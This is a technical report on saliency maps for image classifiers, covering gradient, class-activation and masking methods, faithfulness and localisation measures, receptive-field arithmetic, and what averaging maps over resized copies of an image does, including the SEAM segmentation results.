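# Combining saliency maps from several sizes of an image: methods and evidence of faithfulness

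## Attribution maps and how they are judged

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output of a vision model. Laid over the image as a heatmap, it lets a person check whether a model that answered "cow" relied on the cow or on the grass. Many maps are noisy, and others are so coarse that they show little more than a blob. One remedy is to compute maps for several resized copies of the image, bring them back to a common size and merge them into one. Judging how much this helps requires knowing how the individual maps are made and what the usual tests measure.

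The model in most of this work is an image classifier, which takes an image x as an array of numbers and returns one number, the class score S(x), for each class it can name. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gradient-based methods usually explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

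Nearly all the classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below. The network applies the same weights at every position in that layer, which produces a grid of responses called a channel. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative responses with zero.

### Three families of map

The oldest of the three families uses the input gradient. Close to a given image, a linear function approximates the class score, and the coefficients of that function are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and his co-authors took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels as the value for each pixel:

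M(i, j) = max over colours of | ∂S / ∂x(i, j, colour) |

A high value means a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network and gives a separate value for every pixel.

The gradient map also tends to look like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) traced this to sharp changes in the derivatives. They gradually added a small random perturbation to one image and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives changed sharply, even though a person could not have told the first image from the last and the model classified every step correctly. This is unsurprising in a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet.

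The speckle may not be an error. Smilkov and his co-authors acknowledged that pixels scattered across the image might really be central to the model's decision, and eight years later *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described the point as uncertain. If some of the speckle reflects how the model decides, removing it also removes information about the model.

Class activation maps (CAMs) come from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Reversing the order of the two sums gives a map:

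M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j)

Here fₖ(i, j) is the response of channel k at grid position (i, j), and wₖ is the weight that links channel k to the class. Summing the map over all positions gives the class score, apart from a constant factor and any bias term. For this kind of network, a CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the grid cells.

Other architectures have no such weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained substitutes from gradients. Their method averages the derivative of the class score with respect to channel k over all Z grid positions, uses the result as that channel's weight, and sets negative values of the final map to zero:

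αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂fₖ(i, j)

M(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ fₖ(i, j) )

On the type of network Zhou and his co-authors used, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant, so CAM is a special case. Many later methods keep the weighted sum and change only the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 such methods. One of them, Score-CAM, masks the image with each channel in turn and uses the resulting class score as the weight.

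The third family treats the network as a sealed box, hides parts of the image and records what happens to the output. An early case is the occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). In its usual form a blank square moves across the image, and each pixel receives the average drop in score over the squares that covered it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the moving square with thousands of random masks:

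M(i, j) ≈ (1 / pN) Σₙ S(x ⊙ mₙ) mₙ(i, j)

Each of the N masks mₙ multiplies the image pixel by pixel, p is the average value of a mask, and S is here the class probability. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and his co-authors used 8,000 masks per image for a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, so the method is slow. Each mask starts as a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones and is enlarged to the size of the image by interpolation, which makes the resulting map smooth regardless of the model.

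### Why class activation maps are coarse

A ResNet-50 usually receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer halves the width and height to 112, a pooling step halves them again to 56, and three further halvings leave a grid of 7 by 7. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) and *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) describe these steps layer by layer. The last grid has 2,048 channels, which a CAM adds together into a single map of 49 values, compared with 50,176 pixels in the image.

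To display the map, software stretches its 49 values over the image, commonly by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. About 99.9 per cent of the values in the displayed heatmap are interpolated, so its soft contours come from the stretching and carry no information about the model.

The stride of a layer is the distance, in pixels of the input image, between neighbouring units, and it sets how finely a map samples the image. For the last grid of a ResNet-50, the stride is 224 / 7, or 32 pixels. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. If a unit covers 3 by 3 units of the layer below, each of those covers 3 by 3 pixels, and neighbouring patches are one pixel apart, the unit's receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. The field grows with every further layer. Resizing the image changes how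 much of the scene fits inside the receptive field.

Both quantities grow with depth, so units in higher layers capture larger areas with lower spatial accuracy, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) observed in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Zhou and his co-authors had already found that a network with a finer final grid located objects better. They cut the last layers from GoogLeNet, so that its final grid measured 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, and retrained it. The share of images on which its five best guesses included no correctly named and placed box fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, even though the network had become slightly worse at classification. They attributed the original network's higher error to its small grid. That is plausible, but removing the layers also changed the layers that feed the map.

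Taking the map from an earlier layer of an unchanged network also gives a finer grid, but early units respond to simple things such as edges and colours. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved towards the shallow layers of a ResNet. Enlarging the image gives more grid cells while still using the late layer. Zhang and colleagues listed rescaling and shifting the image among the known remedies for coarse maps.

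### Faithfulness, localisation and spatial coherence

People may call an attribution map "better" for any of three qualities. Faithfulness is how closely the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Localisation is how much of the map falls on the object a human has labelled, whether or not the model relied on all of that object. Spatial coherence is the degree to which neighbouring pixels receive similar scores and form connected regions.

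An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier learned to recognize boats from photographs that all show them on open water, and its "boat" score now depends only on the water. Painting out the hull would leave the score unchanged, but painting out the water would make it collapse. Four maps of the same photograph would then fare as follows.

| Map | Faithful | On the labelled boat | Coherent |
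|---|---|---|---|
| Even patch over the water | yes | no | yes |
| Scattered pixels across the water | yes | no | no |
| Even patch over the hull | no | yes | yes |
| Scattered pixels on the hull | no | yes | no |

Most people would probably pick the map with an even patch over the hull as the best explanation, but it does not accurately describe the model.

A small experiment by Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, comes close to this with a real network. He trained a classifier to tell cats from cars after adding a white square, 5 pixels on a side, to the top-left corner of every car picture. The classifier reached 98 per cent accuracy on test pictures marked in the same way and 63 per cent on unmarked ones, so it clearly depended on the square. On the marked pictures, the highest point of the input gradient map fell inside the square 96 per cent of the time, and the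 highest point of the Grad-CAM map always did. Both maps correctly showed what the model relied on, but they would have failed a test of whether they pointed at the car.

Localisation can stand in for faithfulness only if we assume that a well-trained model bases its predictions on the object itself, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) state in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. They add that even then a good map need not cover the whole object, because the model may use only a few distinctive parts. The field's terminology is also confusing. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by "visual coherence", and their example of it, highlights that lie only on the object, is what this report calls localisation.

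### The measures

Petsiuk et al. introduced the insertion and deletion scores, which test faithfulness by altering the image. The deletion test ranks the pixels by their value in the map, sets the highest-ranked batch to zero, runs the classifier, and repeats with the next batch until every pixel is zero. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed give an area of about 0.23, while 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 give about 0.54. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels the model depends on should make the probability fall early.

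Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance, and a larger area is better. Figures from different papers are seldom comparable because the details vary. For example, Li and colleagues subtract the score of the starting image, and *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses blur for deletion as well. Both scores mainly assess the ranking of the pixels, as Martino and Tschiatschek note, so doubling every value in a map would not change either score.

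The simplest test of localisation is the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues. It takes the highest point of the map for a given class and counts a hit if that point lies on a labelled object of the class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, computed for each class and then averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues widened the labelled region by 15 pixels to make the test fairer to maps only 7 cells across.

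The two kinds of test can favour different methods. Petsiuk and colleagues report that, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, RISE beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.727 against 0.677) and deletion (0.108 against 0.123). In the pointing game on another collection, PASCAL VOC, CAM scored slightly higher than RISE, with 90.6 per cent against 88.9.

A single well-placed peak is not enough for a saliency map to overlap well with a segmentation mask, which marks the object pixel by pixel. To measure the overlap, evaluators keep every pixel of the map above some threshold, then divide the area that this region shares with the mask by the total area that the two cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). A region of 300 pixels that shares 200 with a mask of 400 has an IoU of 200 / 500, or 0.4. The mean IoU (mIoU) is usually the average over classes.

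Total variation measures spatial coherence, or rather the lack of it. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels of the map:

TV(M) = Σᵢⱼ ( | M(i+1, j) − M(i, j) | + | M(i, j+1) − M(i, j) | )

Total variation is lower for smooth maps than for speckled ones. Maps need a common range of values before comparison, because multiplying a map by ten multiplies its total variation by ten. The formula does not use the classifier or the labelled object.

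The last test checks whether a map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a network's trained weights with random ones, beginning at the output layer and working down, and recompute the map after each step. They compare each new map with the original, for instance by rank correlation, which is high when both maps rank the pixels in nearly the same order. A map that describes what the network has learned should change substantially as the learned weights are replaced.

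In their experiments, the input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the experimenters randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same check, with the same rank correlation, to a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

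## What resizing an image changes, and what a combined map explains

Resizing an image changes the size of the network's last feature grid, the share of the scene inside each receptive field, and how large objects appear compared with those in the training images. Even though the network's weights stay the same, saliency maps from copies of different sizes can therefore differ for reasons other than noise.

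### Receptive field arithmetic

The size of a receptive field follows from two properties of each layer. The first is the width k of its kernel, the patch of the layer below that feeds one unit. The second is its step t, the number of positions the kernel moves between neighbouring units. Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the stride, both in pixels of the input image. At the image itself both equal 1, and each further layer l gives

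rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · jₗ₋₁

jₗ = jₗ₋₁ · tₗ

A kernel of width k spans k − 1 gaps between units of the layer below. Each gap is jₗ₋₁ pixels wide, so the receptive field grows by (k − 1)jₗ₋₁ pixels. The calculation for a small network with three convolutions and two pooling steps is as follows.

| Layer | Kernel k | Step t | Receptive field r | Stride j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | – | 1 | 1 |
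| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 | 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 8 + 1 × 2 = 10 | 4 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 | 4 |

The convolutions all have kernels of the same width, but they widen the receptive field by 2, 4 and 8 pixels because each pooling step doubles the distance that later kernels span. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) apply the same recursion to the 18 layers of Impala, an image network for agents that play video games, and get a receptive field of 141 pixels and a stride of 8.

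Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recursion to get the final width in a single formula:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · t₁ t₂ … tₗ₋₁

Many layers add a border of zeros, called padding, around their input. The formula does not include padding, but padding affects units near the edge of the image, whose fields lie partly over it. In networks whose layers branch and rejoin, such as ResNets, the path with the largest field determines the field size.

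Araujo and his co-authors computed a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives 427 pixels for the software library torchvision's version, which halves its grid at slightly different layers. Both fields are wider than the usual 224-pixel input.

### Coverage of the original image

If s is the scale factor, one pixel of the resized image stands for 1/s pixels of the original in each direction. A unit that covers r pixels of the resized image therefore covers r/s pixels of the original, and neighbouring units lie j/s original pixels apart. Halving the image doubles the coverage. Doubling the image halves the coverage but gives a finer grid. For torchvision's ResNet-50 and an original of 224 by 224 pixels, the figures are:

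| Scale factor | Side of the input | Last grid | Field in original pixels | Unit spacing in original pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 4 by 4 | 854 | 64 |
| 1 | 224 | 7 by 7 | 427 | 32 |
| 2 | 448 | 14 by 14 | 214 | 16 |
| 4.46 | 1,000 | about 31 by 31 | 96 | 7 |

A saliency map from a shrunken copy of an image imitates a map from a network with larger receptive fields. Many saliency methods, however, never shrink the image below the network's usual input size. CAMERAS averages class activation maps over enlarged copies, and SESS enlarges the image and explains it window by window. Enlarging the image makes each unit cover less of the original scene but gives the map a finer grid.

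A finer grid also does not necessarily add detail. In the experiments of Trumpp and colleagues, a larger input did add detail, because the game software drew each scene at the higher resolution. When the side of the image went from 64 to 112 pixels, the grid grew from 8 by 8 to 14 by 14, and one field spanned 125 per cent of the image's width instead of 220 per cent. Enlarging a stored photograph changes the grid in the same way, but interpolation fills the new pixels with mixtures of the old ones.

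Trumpp and colleagues also report that their agents' gradient maps were more localised at higher resolutions. But each agent was trained at its own image size, so we can't infer from this how enlarging an image changes the maps of a fixed model.

### Why a smaller copy only approximates a larger field

A half-size copy of an image has only a quarter of the original's pixels, whereas a network with receptive fields twice as wide would still receive all of them. If each new pixel is the average of a 2 by 2 block, any pattern that varies only within the blocks disappears, so a checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes an even grey. No map computed on the copy can reflect that pattern, however much the model relies on it at full size.

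Wide fields may lose some detail too. *Effective Receptive Field Ordering Matters for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) argues that stretching a unit's field makes the unit respond more to gradual variation than to fine variation. But a wide-field network can learn during training to preserve the detail that helps with its task, unlike a resizing step added afterwards.

The weights also suit a certain range of object sizes. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, start from the standard way of preparing pictures. During training, software cuts a random region out of each photograph and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels. At test time it takes a large central crop instead. Touvron and his co-authors calculate that the same object appears on average only 0.80 times as large in testing as in training, and sometimes only a third as large.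 They then fed a ResNet-50 that had learned at 224 pixels with inputs of other sizes and recorded its accuracy on ImageNet:

| Side of the input | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Moderate enlargement helps, because it brings objects closer to their training size, and even doubling the input raises the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Shrinking does much more harm. Reducing the side from the usual 224 pixels to 128 raises the error rate from 23.0 to 34.6 per cent. So the model works worst on the copies that widen the coverage, and a map from such a copy may well explain the score of a class that the model no longer predicts. The comparison probably makes enlargement look somewhat better than it is, since Touvron and colleagues resized the original photographs, and their larger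 inputs could contain detail that an enlarged 224-pixel copy would lack.

*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) supports the object-size explanation. Sharing one set of weights across several input sizes raised accuracy at the high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest. Both effects weakened when the experimenters made apparent object sizes in training and testing more similar.

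Resizing an image also changes the responses inside the network. Touvron and his co-authors examined the 2,048 channel averages that the last layer of a ResNet-50 turns into class scores. At 224 pixels, 0.5 per cent of these averages were zero and 1.2 per cent exceeded 2. At 64 pixels, where the last grid is only 2 by 2, the shares were 29.8 and 11.9 per cent. Class activation maps use the same channels, so their raw values may not be comparable between copies of different sizes. Touvron and his co-authors corrected for the shift by training the last layers a little further at the new size. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but a map computed after such training would explain a different model from the original.

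In *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* (2020), Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues give evidence that size affects the features themselves. They took the channel averages from a deep layer of Inception-v3, another image classifier, and used pictures of albatrosses to fit a linear formula that predicts how much of the picture an object fills. On new albatross pictures, the formula explained about 84 per cent of the variance in size, using only about 40 of the 1,280 channels. On racing cars, it still explained 56 per cent. Cars and albatrosses activate largely different channels, so the formula could not have worked so well on cars just because a bigger object fills more of the grid. Some channels evidently respond to size itself, so the maps of a small and a large copy can rest on different features.

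Andrearczyk and his co-authors used natural differences in object size instead of resized copies, because resizing leaves artefacts that can correlate strongly with the network's responses. Multi-scale maps are made from resized copies, so they cannot avoid this problem.

Shrinking every picture and then enlarging it again can show whether an enlarged copy changes a network's behaviour through its size or through its detail. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) used this control with small networks trained on 32-pixel images, comparing their features with brain recordings at six input sizes up to 224 pixels. The advantage of an untrained network over a trained one grew with input size, even when the enlarged pictures contained no detail beyond 32 pixels. However, a later note on the paper reports that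 this growth falls from 0.031 to 0.002 when the analysis puts the network's units on a common scale. The control is still useful for saliency work, where the effects of size and detail are easy to confuse.

### The effective receptive field

In practice, the central pixels of a receptive field matter most, although the arithmetic so far treats all its pixels alike. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measured each pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative of the unit's response with respect to that pixel, and called the part of the field with appreciable influence the effective receptive field.

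Their simplest case is a stack of layers in one dimension, each with a kernel of two equal weights. A pixel influences a unit through every path that connects them. After four layers the field is five pixels wide, and the numbers of paths are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. As the layers multiply, these counts approach a bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and kernels of width k, the two widths are

theoretical field = n(k − 1) + 1

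standard deviation of the influence = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

Twenty layers with kernels of width 3 have a theoretical receptive field of 41 pixels. Influence within that field has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95 per cent of it comes from the central 15 pixels. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field grows only with the square root of depth. Luo et al. extended the result to random weights and, under extra assumptions, to ReLU networks.

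Training widens the effective field, but it remains smaller than the theoretical field. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150 during training, while the theoretical field was 505 pixels across.

Kim and colleagues measured the effective receptive fields of standard ResNets. They averaged the positive gradients of a central unit in the last grid over many bird photographs and fitted a bell curve to the result. The curve's standard deviation was 62 to 65 pixels for ResNet-50 and about 60 for ResNet-152, whose theoretical receptive field is more than three times as wide. These trained networks did not show the square-root growth with depth that Luo and colleagues derived.

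Shrinking an image can matter even where the theoretical field already covers the whole picture, because the effective field then spans more of the scene and the central unit weights the scene far more evenly. In a 224-pixel image, the edge lies 112 pixels from the centre. With a standard deviation of 63 pixels, a pixel at the edge has about a fifth of the influence of a central pixel. If the curve keeps its width in pixels when the image shrinks to half size, its standard deviation becomes 126 original pixels, and the influence at the edge rises to about two thirds.

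Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, computed effective fields for ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that their standard deviation grew by a factor of 2.29 on average from one stage of the network to the next. Halving the image doubles the standard deviation, so it increases coverage slightly less than moving one stage deeper does.

Shrinking an image can also bring in context that a network would not have learned to use. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) reports on U-Nets, networks that outline structures in images, trained to trace blood vessels. Their effective fields levelled off at around 20 pixels, even when the design allowed much wider ones. A network may thus make little use of a larger theoretical field, whereas shrinking the image brings more of the scene into the centre of every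 unit's field.

Vision transformers weaken the analogy further. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, every 16 by 16 patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on. The theoretical field is therefore the whole image at any scale factor. Resizing changes the number of patches and how much of the original image each one contains.

*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) points out that a global theoretical field need not produce a global effective one. *VisionHOPE* (2026) measured the second processing block of several image models, averaging across 50,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels. The influence on central units was still concentrated around the centre in DeiT-S, a small transformer, and local in ResNet-50. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) describes the field of DeiT-S as global but centred, and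 that of Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, as local. Results for one kind of transformer may not carry over to another.

### The general recipe

Whatever the architecture, nearly all multi-scale methods are variations on the same procedure:

1. Resize the image by each scale factor.
2. Compute an attribution map on every copy, for the same class.
3. Map each result back to the size of the original.
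4. Normalise the maps to a common range.
5. Give each map a weight, often the same for all.
6. Merge the maps by their mean, maximum or product.

Stretching a saliency map back to the size of the image can shift it. Araujo and his co-authors show that if each layer has an odd kernel size k and pads its input by (k − 1)/2 on each side, the receptive fields of the last grid centre on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on for a stride of 32. Ordinary bilinear stretching usually treats each value as the middle of a 32-pixel cell, so it places the first one at pixel 15.5. The map then sits about 16 pixels too far to the right and too far down in the resized image, which is 31 pixels of the original for a half-size copy and 8 for a double-size one. Because the shift differs between sizes, merging the maps without first correcting their positions would blur together peaks that belong to the same place.

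Normalising makes the maps comparable but discards their strength. Suppose the image gives the model strong evidence for a cow at full size and hardly any at half size. If software rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, the weak evidence in the half-size map counts as much as the strong evidence in the full-size map. Weights can correct this, for instance by giving less weight to a copy with a low class score, but someone has to choose them.

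The rule for merging the maps matters just as much. If a pixel receives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 from three maps, the mean is 0.4, the maximum is 0.9 and the product is 0.018. The maximum keeps anything marked at a single scale, including noise. The product favours regions that score highly at every scale, and a single zero erases a pixel. If an object's outline matters only at the large scale and its overall shape only at the small one, the product can remove both.

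### What the averaged gradient describes

For input gradients we can work out exactly what a combined map explains. Averaging blocks of pixels and bilinear interpolation are both linear operations, so we can write the resized image as z = Rx, where x is the original as a list of pixel values and R is a matrix of fixed weights. The class score of the resized copy is S(Rx). By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to one original pixel is

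∂S(Rx) / ∂xᵢ = Σₖ Rₖᵢ · ∂S / ∂zₖ

and for all pixels together

∇ₓ S(Rx) = Rᵀ ∇S(Rx)

The transpose Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. It passes each resized pixel's value back to the original pixels in proportion to their contributions to that pixel. After shrinking, this divides the derivative of each pixel in the smaller image among the original pixels that went into it. After enlarging, it adds up the derivatives of all the new pixels that came from the same original pixel. Simply interpolating the gradient map would generally give different values.

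Now compute this for several scale factors and average the results with weights wₛ. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

Σₛ wₛ Rₛᵀ ∇S(Rₛx) = ∇ₓ [ Σₛ wₛ S(Rₛx) ]

The expression in brackets is itself a classifier that scores each copy of the image separately and averages the scores. The combined map is the exact gradient of this averaged model.

People do use classifiers that average predictions over several resolutions, which Touvron and colleagues mention as an established way to raise accuracy. The combined gradient is the right one to compute for these classifiers. Most users, however, want to know why their model gave its answer to one image at one size. The combined gradient belongs to a different model that includes theirs as one part. The two models' gradients may well agree on many images, but the algebra does not guarantee it.

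The identity fails if software takes absolute values before averaging, or merges the maps by maximum or product. Dividing each map by its own largest value makes the weights depend on the image, so no single fixed averaged model underlies all the maps. Original class activation maps follow a similar rule. Each map divides the score of its copy of the image among the grid cells, so a plain average of the maps divides the average score, provided that stretching the maps preserves their mean values. Grad-CAM breaks this rule when it sets negative values to zero.

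Disagreement between the maps also makes it hard to treat their average as a better explanation of the original model. If a method were scale equivariant, resizing the image would resize the map in the same way and change nothing else. All the maps would then agree once aligned, and merging them could only provide a finer grid. Real maps disagree, partly, perhaps, because of the erratic variation that makes gradient maps look noisy, which averaging usefully reduces. The rest of the disagreement reflects real differences in how the model responds to small and large copies of the image, and averaging hides those differences.

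Four pixels in a row are enough to show the effect. Let the gradient at full size be (3, −1, 2, 0). The half-size copy has two pixels, each the average of a neighbouring pair:

R = ( ½ ½ 0 0 ; 0 0 ½ ½ )

Suppose that the gradient on this copy is (2, 2). The transpose gives half of each value to either member of the pair, which makes (1, 1, 1, 1). This map is completely flat and locates nothing. The mean of the two maps is

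½ [ (3, −1, 2, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1) ] = (2, 0, 1.5, 0.5)

Total variation falls from 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 to 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5. By that measure the combined map is twice as smooth, although the half-size copy added no information about where the important pixels are. Total variation fell only because the map's values were halved. If we stretch both maps to run from 0 to 1, they become identical, (1, 0, 0.75, 0.25).

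After the merge, the values nevertheless describe the full-size model less accurately. A slight increase in the second pixel lowers that model's score, but the pixel's entry is now 0. The fourth pixel has an entry of 0.5 even though it has no first-order influence on the score. Ranking pixels by absolute gradient would put the second above the fourth before the merge and below it afterwards.

Whatever the half-size gradient's two values are, the transpose gives both pixels of a pair the same amount, so the average halves the difference within each pair. Averaging therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which is an operation, such as blurring, that keeps gradual variation and removes fine variation. A fair test of a combined map needs to compare it with a blurred version of the single-size map.

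## Averaging class activation maps over whole resized images

Researchers in weakly supervised segmentation routinely average CAMs over several image sizes. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class and is normally trained on images in which people have outlined each object by hand. Outlining is slow, so these researchers try to use only labels that list the classes in each image. They train an ordinary classifier on these labels, compute a CAM for each class in the image and keep the pixels where it exceeds a threshold. They then train the segmentation network on the resulting regions instead of hand-drawn outlines.

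The tests in this field score maps by their overlap with hand-drawn masks, so they measure localisation rather than faithfulness. If the classifier needed only the head to recognise a dog, a faithful map would cover only the head, while a useful outline would still cover the whole dog.

### What small and large copies contribute

The usual combination is a plain average over m scale factors:

M(i, j) = (1/m) Σₛ Mₛ(i, j)

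Here Mₛ is the CAM of the copy with scale factor s, resized to match the original image. *Mixed-UNet* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula with scale factors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold.

The maps being averaged differ systematically with image size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, found that small inputs give maps that spill over the object's edges, while large inputs give maps that shrink to its most distinctive part, such as a dog's head. Their pixel counts confirmed this. Relative to correctly marked pixels, small inputs had the most background wrongly marked as object, and large inputs had the most object pixels missed.

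Receptive fields are a plausible explanation. On a half-size copy, each grid cell covers twice as much of the scene in each direction, so a cell beside the dog still responds to it. On a double-size copy, a cell in the middle of the dog's flank may cover little but fur, which could belong to many animals.

The best threshold also changes with size, because it has to be high enough to remove the spill on small inputs and low enough to keep the faint parts of the object on large ones. Averaging gives a single map to threshold, but the two kinds of error do not necessarily cancel, as shown by this example of a row of six pixels in which the object occupies pixels 2 to 5. The last column gives the highest IoU that any threshold can reach.

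| Map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills over both edges | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Marks only the middle | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of these two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Spills to the left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Spills to the right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
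| Average of these two | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.00 |

Averaging a map that is too wide with one that is too narrow gives a map no better than the wide one, because the outer part of the object still has the same value as the background next to it. If two maps both cover the whole object but extend past it on different sides, their average separates the object from the background perfectly, because only the object is highlighted in both. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on whether the maps make different mistakes about where the object's edge lies.

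### The SEAM test

The clearest measurements come from a second paper by the same group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, SEAM, trains a network to give consistent maps at different sizes. During training the network processes each image together with a copy shrunk to 0.3 of its size, and an extra term in the training objective penalises the difference between the two maps:

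penalty = ‖ resize(M(x)) − M(resize(x)) ‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. The penalty is zero when the map is scale equivariant.

Wang and colleagues compared SEAM with an ordinary network of the same type on the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images. The figures are mIoU in per cent.

| Scale factor | Ordinary network | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
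| 0.5 | 40.17 | 49.35 |
| 1 | 46.10 | 51.57 |
| 1.5 | 47.51 | 52.25 |
| 2 | 46.12 | 49.79 |
| All four averaged | 47.43 | 55.41 |

For the ordinary network, averaging four maps was no better than using the single map at scale 1.5, but it beat the map at the original size by 1.33 points. Someone without masks to find the best scale may therefore still prefer the average, which avoids a bad choice such as 0.5. For SEAM, the average beat the best single scale by 3.16 points.

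Wang and colleagues tried every background threshold against the true masks and reported the highest score, so all these figures are best cases. The 0.08-point difference between 47.43 and 47.51 is too small to be meaningful.

Averaging has little to add when maps already agree, so the gain of 3.16 points requires that SEAM's maps still differ between sizes. Scale equivariance alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. Training seems to have removed much of the systematic variation between maps that are too wide and maps that are too narrow, and left errors that partly cancel. The even quality of the maps probably helps too. SEAM's worst size scores 2.9 points below its best, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary network, so no single size worsens the average as much.

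SEAM also changes more than the training objective. It adds a pixel correlation module, which replaces each pixel's score by a weighted average of the scores of pixels with similar features:

y(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) M(j)

The weight a(i, j) grows with the similarity between the features at pixels i and j, and the weights for each pixel add up to one. The features come from the image itself and from two earlier stages of the network, so the module can follow edges that the coarse CAM misses. In a step-by-step comparison, the equivariance penalty alone raised the mIoU from 47.43 to 49.90. Adding the module raised it to 55.08, and concentrating part of the training on the hardest pixels raised it to 55.41.

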